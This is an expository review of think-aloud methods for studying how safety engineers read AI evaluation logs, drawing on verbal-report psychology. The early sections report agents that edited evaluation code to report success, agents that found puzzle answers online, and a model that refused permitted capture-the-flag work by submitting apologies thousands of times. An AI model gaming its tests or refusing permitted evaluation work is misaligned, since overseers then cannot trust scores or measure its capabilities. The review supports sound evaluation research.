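# Think-aloud studies of how safety engineers use AI evaluation harnesses, and the limits of their validity

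## What evaluators do with a harness, and why someone would watch them

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work on a task, and researchers treat the record of their speech, called a verbal protocol, as data about how they reason. Psychologists use the method to study problem solving, and software designers use it to find out where an interface confuses people. Cognitive scientists use it less than they once did. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to the labour of transcribing and annotating speech, which keeps samples small.

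Small samples are less of a problem when the people being studied are few and their judgment has large consequences, which is largely true of safety engineers. Safety engineers build, run or interpret safety evaluations of AI systems. They include red-teamers, who try to make a system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Safety engineers do much of their work in an evaluation harness, software that runs an AI system on a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out, so someone has to decide whether to believe them.

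### Inspect, part by part

*Inspect* is an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An evaluation starts with a dataset, typically a table with one column for the input (the prompt sent to the model) and another for the target (the right answer or guidance for grading). The documentation's example is based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to see whether a person can infer someone else's false belief. In one row, Noah leaves the patio, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to answer where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry".

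A solver turns the input into an answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the output, but evaluators can chain several together. In the Sally-Anne example, the first prompts for step-by-step reasoning, the second generates an answer and the third has the model criticise that answer. A solver can also be an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. Tools are functions that the evaluator makes available to the model, such as one that runs a shell command.

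Evaluators don't want a model's shell commands running unrestricted on their own computers, so they run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is often a Docker container (roughly, a small sealed-off computer inside the real one). Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's account of the sandboxing tools. The institute has also helped the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt these tools. Because the sandbox is separate, it can malfunction even when the model is working perfectly.

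When the solver has finished, a scorer compares the output with the target, either by matching text or by having another model grade it. Inspect then writes everything to a log, which the evaluator opens in a log viewer. The viewer lists the samples with their scores, and clicking a sample shows its messages, scoring details and other metadata. For an agent, this message history is the agent transcript, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and outputs during one run.

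Scores can be wrong even for simple questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* guide warns that a scorer may miss an answer that is in the output, or may treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. It advises opening the sample to check when a case looks suspicious.

### After the score arrives

Agents give evaluators much more to look at, and their scores can be too high or too low. The cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected include agents that found the answers to security puzzles in online blogs, and agents that edited the evaluation code to report success. Other scores were too low. Tool errors accounted for more than half the failed tasks in some evaluations, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

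In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), Wynne and Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute describe in detail how they checked their own evaluation results. They tested nine models from two developers on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden string, the flag. Each model attempted each task ten times in Inspect, producing 6,390 agent transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. The overall results looked unremarkable. Newer models solved more tasks, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of them at least once.

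Then the team read a sample of the failures from ten tasks. One model, which they label B4, kept refusing to do the work. The agent had a tool for submitting a flag, and B4 used it to submit apologies. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. In at least 30% of its attempts B4 did not engage with the task at all, so the institute could not say whether it was able to solve those tasks. Three other models made a first attempt and then drifted off: they declared the task impossible, or asked the user for help, although their instructions were to work without one. (One of these resignations begins "My dearest friend".)

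Tool use was faulty too. The models were supposed to make a tool call in every message, but three did so in fewer than 75% of theirs. After each message without one, the harness inserted a prompt to continue. These prompts took up space in the model's limited context window, which may have made the problem worse. Some models that could reason at length before answering hardly did so, even with reasoning set to "high".

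So a fail mark in this data could mean several things. The institute acknowledges that it is unclear how many more tasks the models would have solved if the faults had been repaired.

The same account describes the readers only briefly. They read the transcripts first, and the suspicions they formed shaped what they later counted. For example, they plotted message length against tool calls only after noticing that some models grew long-winded as they gave up. The authors concede that the reading needed a tighter protocol, and they offer two different definitions of an "issue" in an agent transcript.

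Software can do some of the reading. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs, runs scanners over agent transcripts. A scanner searches the text for a pattern or asks a language model a question about it. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has detected that it is being evaluated, and calls to unavailable tools. Evaluators can also write their own scanners. The first example in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation checks whether a misconfigured environment kept the agent from completing its task.

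A person still has to choose the question and decide whether to believe the answer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" and missed refusals that were clear to a human reader. The paper also says that people are often tempted to rush or skip the manual reading of transcripts.

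In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine a single run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent, or orchestrator, made 554 tool calls and delegated work to sub-agents 79 times. The run generated about 13 million tokens, the word-fragments that language models read and write, and 89% of them came from the sub-agents. If a token is three quarters of an English word, a person reading at normal speed would need about four months of full-time work to read it all.

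Transect, a package built on Scout, has a language model label each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs by activity. The model labelled only two as forming a hypothesis, while a long stretch at the start went on permissions and other infrastructure work. The agent may tend toward tractable chores, the setup may support research badly, or the thinking may have happened somewhere that the agent transcript does not cover. Pilditch and colleagues write that Transect cannot distinguish these explanations by itself, so the reviewer has to judge between them. Five passes by the same labelling model agreed unanimously on about 82% of the outputs, but that measures consistency, and the labels have not yet been checked against human ones.

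### A score of zero

The same difficulty arises in a case small enough for one person to work through in an afternoon. An evaluator gives an agent ten attempts at a capture-the-flag task. The flag is on a second machine, which the agent has to reach over a network. The harness marks all ten attempts incorrect, so the agent scores zero. The evaluator then has to work out whether the agent lacked the ability or the sandbox was broken.

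Sometimes the harness itself separates a fault from a wrong answer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide, an unexpected fault, such as a lost connection to a remote container, ends the sample in an error state. The harness can return expected errors, such as a timeout or a missing permission, to the model so that it can try something else. A failed attempt to reach another machine also reaches the agent as ordinary output. The agent then tries another address and another tool, and eventually gives up. On a quick read, this can look very much like poor networking ability.

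Ordinary mistakes would produce this. The Docker configuration that Inspect generates by default has no network access, and the guide recommends the same setting for hand-written configurations unless the evaluation needs a network. Using that setting on both machines here would cut the agent off from its target, which is an easy mistake to make because the guide's own two-container example has it on both. Similarly, if a command prints more than 10 megabytes, the built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and still report success, so the agent searches for a flag in text that is missing its beginning. The scorer might also be at fault, or the agent might have refused, so "ability or sandbox" is already a simplification.

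An evaluator who wrongly blames the agent for a sandbox fault understates what the agent can do, which is probably the more dangerous mistake in a safety test. One who blames the sandbox too readily will repair it and rerun the test until the agent scores, and will tend to do this for the results that looked odd. Dubois and colleagues opened the transcripts in their worked example because performance was "unexpectedly low". We can't tell from their guide whether they would have read as closely if they had expected a low score. Questions like this are a reason to watch evaluators at work.

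### What a log of clicks leaves out

Someone observing this evaluator would want to learn where they look, when they stop checking, and what makes them trust or discard the zero.

Where evaluators look matters because the easiest thing to read is the agent's own closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the recorded actions in several thousand real coding sessions and found that they referred to about one action in eleven, so an evaluator who reads only the message sees very little of the run. The paper also reviews earlier findings on how people read agent traces. In one small study, software engineers became less engaged as a task went on. In interviews, developers described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb. One interface for finding errors raised people's confidence more than their accuracy,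 so an evaluator's confidence in a score may be poor evidence that the score is sound. The people in these studies were developers and users of agents, however, and evaluators whose job is to doubt results may well read traces differently.

The Inspect harness logs the agent thoroughly but records very little of what the evaluator does. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide, when someone corrects a score, the log can keep the old value and record who changed it and why. It does not list the samples the evaluator opened but did not change.

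A researcher could add a click log to the viewer, but it wouldn't record what the evaluator was thinking. The log might show that the evaluator opened the third attempt, stayed four minutes and went on to the seventh. During those four minutes, they may have been working out what the network error meant, or they may have missed it. They may have opened the seventh attempt to test a theory or because they had run out of ideas. The log would also show when they closed the viewer, but not whether they were satisfied or had to leave for a meeting.

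People who study data analysts have run into this before. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) uses a scheme with five kinds of record: data, visualization, interaction, insight and rationale. Software can capture the first three, but insight and rationale involve reasoning inside the analyst's head and are much harder to observe. Dou and colleagues (2009) were more hopeful in *Recovering Reasoning Process*. They hypothesized that with a well-designed tool, a large amount of an analyst's reasoning is embedded in the interactions, and they set out to measure how much of ten financial analysts' strategies, methods and findings a person could recover from the logs. But grading such a recovery requires evidence of what the analysts were thinking from a source other than the logs.

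The obvious way to learn what evaluators are thinking is to ask them to talk. In concurrent think-aloud, people speak their thoughts while they do the task, and in retrospective think-aloud, they report them afterwards from memory. Reactivity is a change in the work caused by having to talk about it. For example, an evaluator who must keep speaking might check network settings they would otherwise have skipped. Veridicality is how accurately and completely a report matches the thinking it describes.

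As of December 2026, there appears to be no published think-aloud study of safety engineers using a harness such as Inspect from start to finish. The three closest studies are not about safety evaluation. In *AgentStepper* (2026), twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates tried to understand agent runs and find bugs in them, some with a new debugger and some with console output and log files. *XAgen* (2025) draws on interviews with twelve practitioners at one multinational organisation, who found the logs of multi-agent systems hard to use. *Atlas* (2026) draws on interviews with twelve researchers and research engineers who hand long tasks to coding agents nearly every day.

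*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) gets closer to the right people, with 22 interviews about how practitioners red-team language models and why they work that way. The researchers chose interviews partly because they give access to settings that ethnographers, who study people by spending time among them, have trouble entering. That difficulty may explain much of the gap. For example, the UK AI Security Institute published its review without naming the nine models or giving the exact system prompt, both of which an outside researcher would see when recording an evaluator's screen.

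## What people can report about their own thinking: Ericsson and Simon's model

Evaluators who are asked why they rejected a score will usually give a fluent answer, but it may be wrong without they or the researcher noticing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence of such errors. In one study, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

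Some of them may have been embarrassed, as Nisbett and Wilson concede. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described in the same paper, is more informative because it compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet the applicant. Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating.

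The researchers worked out the true influence of a detail by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. They also asked observers who never saw the application to guess how such details would affect them. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rating | Participants' reports compared with true influences | Participants' reports compared with observers' guesses |
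|---|---|---|
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants correctly reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, correlating 0.98 with the true influences. For the other three ratings, the participants' reports were inaccurate, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared theories about what influences such judgments. Most people believe, for example, that good grades make a person look intelligent. A correct explanation is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

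These correlations are less decisive than they look, because each one compares group averages across only five details and so can't show whether any particular woman knew what had swayed her. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that participants did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose the situations they studied largely because they expected people to be wrong about them.

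The comparison with outsiders is still useful for research on evaluators. Nisbett and Wilson argue that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who can describe to some extent how they weigh evidence, may just be remembering the rules they were taught. Similarly, an evaluator who says "I distrusted the zero because network faults are common" may be repeating their training. A researcher could check by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the log why someone might distrust a zero. If the colleague gives the same answer, the explanation is weak evidence of what the evaluator was thinking.

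### What a person can put into words

The participants in these studies answered questions after they had made their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people might do better if a researcher interrupted them partway through a process or told them to watch their own thinking, but called such procedures "ecologically meaningless". Three years later, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposed a theory of when people can report their thoughts and when they have to guess.

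Ericsson and Simon treat speech as data that a theory has to explain, like reaction times or eye movements. Suppose a researcher asks someone whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without remembering anything. But if they name a particular subgoal that fits the moves they made, it is hard to explain their answer except as a memory of solving the problem.

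The theory depends on a distinction between two kinds of memory. Long-term memory is large and fairly permanent, but storing each new item there takes eight to ten seconds. Short-term memory holds only what a person is attending to or has just attended to, perhaps four familiar items at once. Ericsson and Simon call this heeded information, and people can report it directly. They have to retrieve anything older from long-term memory, and they may fail to find it or mistake something similar for it.

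For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold in mind the 45, the 7, a carried 3, the partial product 315 and eventually 765, and they can say all of these aloud. But they can't say how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they retrieve the answer in one step, with nothing in between to report. Similarly, people recognize a familiar face without attending to the features that identify it.

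With practice, people carry out more steps this way. Ericsson and Simon compare the change to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. For example, a new evaluator might work through a network error word by word, while someone who has read thousands of agent transcripts recognises a dead connection and scrolls on. So the evaluators whose judgment is most worth studying may be able to say the least about parts of it. But in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon write that experts do put planning, evaluation and reasoning into words when they think aloud, so an evaluator could recognise the error silently and then talk at length about what to do next.

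People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes difficult, which is often when researchers most want to hear from them. Ericsson and Simon therefore quote a warning from the psychologist Karl Duncker that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". An evaluator who never mentions the network may still have considered it.

### Three levels of verbalization

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much extra work a person must do before speaking. At Level 1, people say thoughts that are already in words, such as the digits in a sum. This should neither slow nor change their thinking. At Level 2, they put a non-verbal thought into words, for example by describing a shape they are picturing. The translation takes time, so they may work more slowly and leave some thoughts unsaid, but their thoughts should still follow the same sequence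 as in silence.

Level 3 covers speech that requires further thinking because the researcher has asked the person to select, explain or infer something. Ericsson and Simon expect this extra thinking to change how the person does the task.

Selecting what to report gives people a second task. In some driving experiments, researchers asked drivers to report every traffic hazard they noticed, so the drivers had to keep checking whether each thing they saw counted as a hazard. An evaluator told to mention "anything suspicious" in an agent transcript would have to check in the same way, and would probably find more that looked suspicious than they would have without the instruction.

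Asking for reasons causes a different problem. People often act without formulating a reason, so they have to work one out when asked. They are then in much the same position as the observers in the job-application experiment, who had only general knowledge to go on. The request can also affect what they do next. Someone who expects to justify every move may plan more carefully or choose moves that are easy to defend. In several puzzle experiments, people solved problems differently when they had to give reasons.

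Even a question that asks only for a fact can suggest an answer. If a moderator asks "Did you think it might be the network?", the evaluator can say yes without remembering any such thought, and may start checking the network because the question sounded like a hint. An unprompted mention of the network is much better evidence that the evaluator thought of it.

Researchers also ask people how they generally do a task. According to Ericsson and Simon, people may answer by describing a procedure they know they follow, by generalising from the parts they remember of a few occasions, by redoing a task in their head and inferring a method from that, or by describing how one ought to do it. The researcher can't tell from the answer which of these happened.

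Asking about one event is safer. Ericsson and Simon give the example of interviews with pilots returning from combat, in which researchers asked each pilot to think of one occasion when they had felt severe disorientation or vertigo, and describe what they saw, heard or felt that brought it on. The pilots only had to remember, because the researchers did the generalising. However, memories of similar events interfere with one another, so an evaluator who has read ten nearly identical failures may well attribute something from the seventh attempt to the third. Asking soon after the event helps, because some of what the person attended to may still be in short-term memory.

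### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon could therefore accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings without giving up on verbal reports. They argue that in many of the studies, the researchers asked too late or gave participants enough background to answer without remembering anything. In other studies, the researchers asked for information that participants had never had. The job-application experiment seems to be one of these. The researchers measured the influence of the spilled coffee by comparing two groups of readers, but each woman had read only one version, so she could have remembered every thought she had and still not known the answer.

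The two sides also interpret differently a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Nisbett and Wilson emphasise that fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the solution had come all at once, so they may never have held the hint in mind long enough to report it.

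Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint. Ericsson and Simon don't discuss this result. It fits their view that people fill gaps in memory by guessing, but also shows that a guess can sound just like a memory.

Their reply has a weakness, which they partly admit. The studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed recorded little about what participants were attending to, so Ericsson and Simon can only speculate that participants never heeded the missing information. If researchers explain every wrong report this way after the fact, no wrong report can count against the theory. To test it, they have to work out beforehand what a person must attend to to do the task. This is possible with simple tasks such as card sorting. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11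 of 34,408 trials. It is much harder when the task is deciding whether to believe a result of zero.

### The standard instructions

The usual think-aloud procedure is designed to keep people at Levels 1 and 2. The researcher asks them to concentrate on the task and say their thoughts as they occur, without describing or explaining them. *The Think Aloud Method*, a practical guide by van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994), covers the instructions, the warm-up and the prompts. The interviewing notes *think alouds* quote its recommended wording, "Try to say everything that goes through your mind", and warn against "tell me what you think", which sounds like a request for an opinion.

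People then practise on something easy. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head, and their 1998 paper gives examples of what people say: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". Someone who knows the problem can follow this. Six times 4 is 24, so the speaker carries the 2. Six times 2 is 12, plus the carried 2 is 14, so the first partial product is 144. Thirty times 24 is 720. The speaker mentions few of these steps and doesn't try to help a listener, which is what the researcher wants.

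A warm-up can also give people practice in describing what they see or imagine. *Attitudes Towards Sport in Early Adolescence* (2026), for instance, had students count the windows in their home while thinking aloud. Most people would have to picture each room to count them, so this is Level 2 practice. It might suit evaluators, who have to take in the layout of a log viewer as well as read text.

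Once the real task starts, the researcher should speak only when the person stops talking, and then say something short and neutral such as "keep on talking". *A Web-Based Interactive Tool to Reduce Childhood Obesity Risk*, a usability study with children, summarises this as the usual advice for adults. Asking "What are you thinking about the network?" would break this rule because it directs the person's attention to the network.

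Many researchers who say they run think-aloud studies ask participants for more than this. In *Usability and feasibility of the longitudinal implementation strategy tracking system*, researchers told participants to say why they were making specific selections and to recommend improvements, which are both Level 3 requests. Such requests may be a sensible way to improve a tool, but the recording will show how people think when they have to justify themselves.

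### Four remarks about a zero

The following four remarks are invented and use the earlier example of the evaluator whose agent has failed all ten attempts to retrieve a flag from a second machine.

An evaluator who says "Connection timed out. Timed out again. Same address." is speaking at Level 1. They are saying words aloud exactly as they read them on the screen or repeat them mentally. The remark shows what they are attending to, but not how they interpret it.

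An evaluator scrolling through the attempts says, "They all go long and then... short, short, short." They are putting into words a pattern they saw in the message lengths, so this is Level 2. The clumsy phrasing is a good sign, because a polished sentence about message length declining in later turns would suggest that they were composing it for a listener.

The moderator asks the evaluator why they opened the configuration file, and the evaluator answers, "I opened the configuration because ten identical failures looked like a network fault." This is a Level 3 report because the moderator asked for a reason. The explanation may be true, but any competent colleague would suggest the same one, and the evaluator may have opened the file out of habit and come up with the explanation afterwards.

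A statement such as "I always rule out the sandbox before I blame the model" is also Level 3, because the evaluator is summarising many occasions. They may be describing what they do or what they believe a careful evaluator should do. The screen recording can at least show whether they did it this time.

Researchers can't tell a remark's level from its wording alone. If the evaluator had muttered "ten the same, that's the network" just before opening the configuration, with no question from the moderator, the remark would probably count as Level 1. It contains the same inference as the answer about the configuration, but the evaluator would have made it to do the task, not to answer a question. Researchers therefore need to know what the moderator had just said, and even then they may disagree. Six researchers at MeasuringU, a usability research firm, timed how long people spent at each level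 in recorded sessions and got different results, often because they found Ericsson and Simon's definitions ambiguous.

### Thinking aloud and explaining to a listener

By 1998, Ericsson and Simon drew the main distinction between thinking aloud and explaining one's thinking to someone else. People who think aloud speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves, while people who explain have to make clear what they are referring to and notice when a sentence has gone wrong. Ericsson and Simon argue that explaining pushes people towards orderly strategies that are easier to communicate, and that their performance often improves as a result. A researcher who wants to know how evaluators normally read a log, but asks them to explain their thinking, would therefore end up studying unusually careful reading.

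Ericsson and Simon were replying to Peter Smagorinsky of the University of Georgia, who doubted that the boundary was so clear. He drew on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who saw language as a tool that people use to develop their thinking. In his summary in *Mind, Culture, and Activity*'s *Abstracts* (1998), Smagorinsky describes speech, including the speech that psychologists collect as data, as something that "potentially enables changes in consciousness". On this view, talking may change how an evaluator thinks. He also wanted researchers to consider the social role of speech in a study, where someone has asked for it and is usually listening. He presented his account as a different perspective with different assumptions, and did not set out to refute Ericsson and Simon's.

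Ericsson and Simon agreed with Smagorinsky about explanations. They objected that he had relied on their early publications and missed the experiments that followed, about 30 of which they had discussed in the 1993 edition of their book *Protocol Analysis*. They wrote that talking did not change the sequence of people's thoughts when researchers gave proper instructions. To counter him, they also quoted Vygotsky's description of inner speech as "disconnected and incomplete", which is how people sound when they think aloud. In a mailing-list message years later, Smagorinsky (2006) called their reply "surprisingly defensive and antagonistic".

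Ericsson and Simon concede that an audience matters. A chess player can't announce a plan in front of an opponent, and a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would frighten the patient. Their solution is to have people think aloud away from that audience. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did this in the 1940s by giving expert chess players positions from unfamiliar games and asking them to think aloud while choosing a move. An evaluator could likewise think aloud while reading saved agent transcripts, without the colleague who built the evaluation in the room. The researcher would still be listening, though, and Ericsson and Simon say that people's expectation that they will explain their thoughts to others is deeply ingrained. Engineers who spend their days justifying decisions to colleagues probably have this expectation too.

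In *Introspection in Problem Solving*, Jäkel and Schreiber conclude that research on problem solving would benefit from embracing introspection. But researchers who want to record ordinary thinking need to know whether talking itself changes it, as Smagorinsky argued. Ericsson and Simon replied that the speakers in his examples were explaining rather than thinking aloud. They may be right, but if researchers reclassify speech as explanation whenever it seems to have changed someone's thinking, they will never find a counterexample. A fair test has to group people by the instructions they received, before anyone looks at how they performed.

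## Whether talking changes the work: the experiments on reactivity

A fair test compares the performance of people who think aloud with that of people who work in silence on the same problems. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, ran one with four very different tasks. By their count, fourteen earlier experiments had made this comparison with suitable instructions. Seven set out to measure reactivity, and in four of those, talking either slowed people down or reduced the number of problems they solved in the time allowed. The other seven checked only in passing and found no effect, but they were generally smaller, and some reported only accuracy or only speed. Russo and colleagues also worried that researchers wouldn't publish an experiment if they found that talking had spoiled it.

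### Four tasks and a silent control

Twenty-four paid students each attended five two-hour sessions. In the first, they used a number puzzle to practise the different ways of reporting. In each of the other four, they did a different task, made up of 45 scored problems of one type. They did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two in silence with a report straight after each problem. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, so they could compare students who talked through a task with others who did it silently.

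Two of the tasks should have been safe under Ericsson and Simon's theory, because the thoughts involved are already in words or numbers. In one, students solved five-letter anagrams, such as turning GORRI into "rigor". In the other, they picked which of two gambles had the higher average payoff, which takes two multiplications. For example, a 32% chance of $6.90 is worth about $2.21 on average and a 54% chance of $4.30 is worth about $2.32, so the second gamble is better.

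Talking seemed more likely to disrupt the other two tasks. Adding three three-digit numbers mentally requires remembering partial results, and Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking could interrupt the silent repetition that keeps those results in memory. Students had to add the columns from right to left without going back, and the researchers tracked their eye movements to check that they did. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard reasoning test, test-takers see a grid of figures with one missing and choose the figure that completes the pattern. Talking about the figures is Level 2 verbalization, and Russo and colleagues thought translating shapes into words might disturb the reasoning as well as slow it down.

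| Task | Expected effect of talking on accuracy | Observed effect on accuracy | Average time in silence | Average time aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | No significant change | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Gambles | None | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Mental addition | Possible loss | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |
| Raven's matrices | Possible change | No significant change | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |

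The times are for correctly solved problems, and the slowdown was statistically significant only for anagrams and gambles.

The theory allowed for the loss on addition but gave no reason to expect the gain on gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that the students were avoiding embarrassment. Multiplying in one's head is tedious, and people tend to take shortcuts that reduce their accuracy. A student who knows that an experimenter will hear the shortcut may do the calculation properly. The researchers call this explanation speculative. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing two groups of only six students, one talking and one silent, although each student did 45 problems.

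If the explanation is right, it matters for evaluators, who also have tedious checks they can skip when nobody is listening. An evaluator who would normally glance at two failed attempts might open all ten with a researcher in the room. The recording would then show unusually thorough work, even if the instructions were perfect and the evaluator followed them exactly.

### Reports made after each problem

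Russo and colleagues also tested three kinds of retrospective report. Students solved a problem silently and then described what they had been thinking. During the description, they looked at only their own answer, at the original problem, or at the problem with their eye movements replayed over it.

Students who saw only their answer had little to help them reconstruct their thinking, so the researchers used their reports to measure forgetting. These students made 74% fewer statements about the matrices than students who had thought aloud, and 25% fewer about the addition problems. On addition, they left out 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the late ones. An evaluator might remember deciding that the network was at fault but forget which line in the agent transcript first made them suspicious.

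Students who saw the problem again could redo it and report the new attempt. After addition problems, they made 13.3 statements on average, compared with 10.1 from students who had talked while adding. (The paper's text calls this a 32% decrease, but its averages show an increase.) Some of the extra statements were probably reconstructions, but students who were adding aloud may have been too busy to mention every step, so the higher count doesn't prove that the students who reported afterward invented anything.

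Replaying students' eye movements produced much fuller reports, with 15.0 statements about each matrix problem compared with 4.6 when students saw only their answer. But the researchers had asked students to explain why they looked where they did, which is a Level 3 request, and the researchers advise treating these reports sceptically. All three comparisons also use concurrent reports as the standard, although talking had changed performance on two of the tasks.

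Reporting afterwards also changed the work. Students now solved the problems in silence, but their accuracy mostly shifted in the same direction as when they thought aloud. They knew they would have to report on each problem, so they may have worked more carefully or memorised something to say.

Russo and colleagues still thought that no other method gave as much insight into thinking as verbal protocols. They advised researchers to include a silent group in each study instead of relying on theory to predict when the method is safe. They considered changing how someone does the task the worst harm and leaving thoughts out of the report less serious, while slowing the person down usually didn't matter. They therefore recommended training people well beforehand and prompting them as little as possible, even if this makes the record less complete.

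### The average of 94 studies

In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later tested Ericsson's theory on much more evidence. They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. For plain thinking aloud, the average correlation between talking and performance was −0.03, which accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the differences in performance. People who described or explained their thoughts did better than silent people, and every kind of talking tended to make tasks take longer.

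Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) break down these results in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*. The figure for thinking aloud comes from 47 studies with 1,995 participants. Another 27 studies, with 875 participants, tested the effect of having people explain their thinking, which accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. This strongly supports Ericsson and Simon's claim that the instructions matter.

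An average effect near zero rules out a large effect that goes the same way on every task, but it is weaker support for the claim that thinking aloud is harmless in any particular task, because gains on some tasks could be cancelling losses on others. This happened in the 1989 experiment by Russo and colleagues. When they tested all four tasks together, they found no significant difference in accuracy between talking and silence, despite the large changes on gambles and addition.

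A more recent experiment found opposite effects that almost cancel when averaged. In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) gave each of 120 students one of two puzzles and up to ten minutes to solve it. One puzzle usually requires a sudden change of viewpoint, and talking cut the share of students who solved it from 57% to 13%. The other was a sum with letters in place of digits, which people can solve step by step, and talking raised the share from 30% to 80%. The average change is a gain of only three percentage points. However, the students who talked also had to explain their procedure, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thinking aloud, and it used only one puzzle of each type.

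Fox and colleagues found the same result whether or not the task was mainly visual, and whether or not it had a time limit. But tasks differ in many other ways, and who is thinking aloud also matters. In *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, Fox and Charness had reported that thinking aloud substantially improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, the test on which it had made no difference to Russo's students. The gain appeared in two experiments with about 30 older adults each, but not in younger adults or on other tasks. Double and Birney (2019) report in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* that Fox and Charness suspected talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

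So a researcher cannot predict from either the theory or the average how talking will affect someone reading an evaluation log. Fox and colleagues also note that few of the studies with a silent condition were designed to test reactivity directly (quoted in Ali and Peebles, 2013, *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*).

Another problem is that the tasks in the experiments above were short. People typically spent less than a minute on each of Russo's problems and at most ten minutes on the Italian puzzles, while evaluators can spend hours on one set of agent transcripts. Over that time they may get used to talking, or they may tire of it and cut corners. Experiments with short problems can't distinguish between these possibilities. Another gap, as Hertzum and Holmegaard point out, is that everyone in the pooled studies did one task at a time.

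### Interruptions and time pressure

Hertzum and Holmegaard tried to fill that gap. Their 32 participants, mostly students at a technical university, tried to break four-digit codes. After each guess they learned how many digits were right and how many were in the right place, as in the game Mastermind. Half thought aloud. For some codes, participants had only 25 seconds per guess. For most codes, a small matching task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. A sound, a white square on the screen, or both announced each interruption.

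Time pressure made the codes harder, but no more so for people who were thinking aloud. This is reassuring for research on evaluators with a release deadline, although a 25-second countdown is a different kind of pressure. People who were thinking aloud did take longer to deal with an interruption (3.71 seconds, compared with 3.38 seconds for the others), perhaps because they noticed the signal later or needed longer to switch tasks.

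The effect on solving the codes is harder to interpret. When only the white square announced the interruptions, people who thought aloud solved 63% of the codes and the others solved 39%. With the sound, or the sound and the square together, there was almost no difference. Hertzum and Holmegaard considered whether talking and listening compete, but this would not explain why talking helped with the silent signal. They compared the groups on many measures, and each group had only 16 people, so the pattern may not hold up in another experiment. Still, it suggests that researchers should be careful about comparing an uninterrupted think-aloud session with an ordinary day at work, when messages keep arriving.

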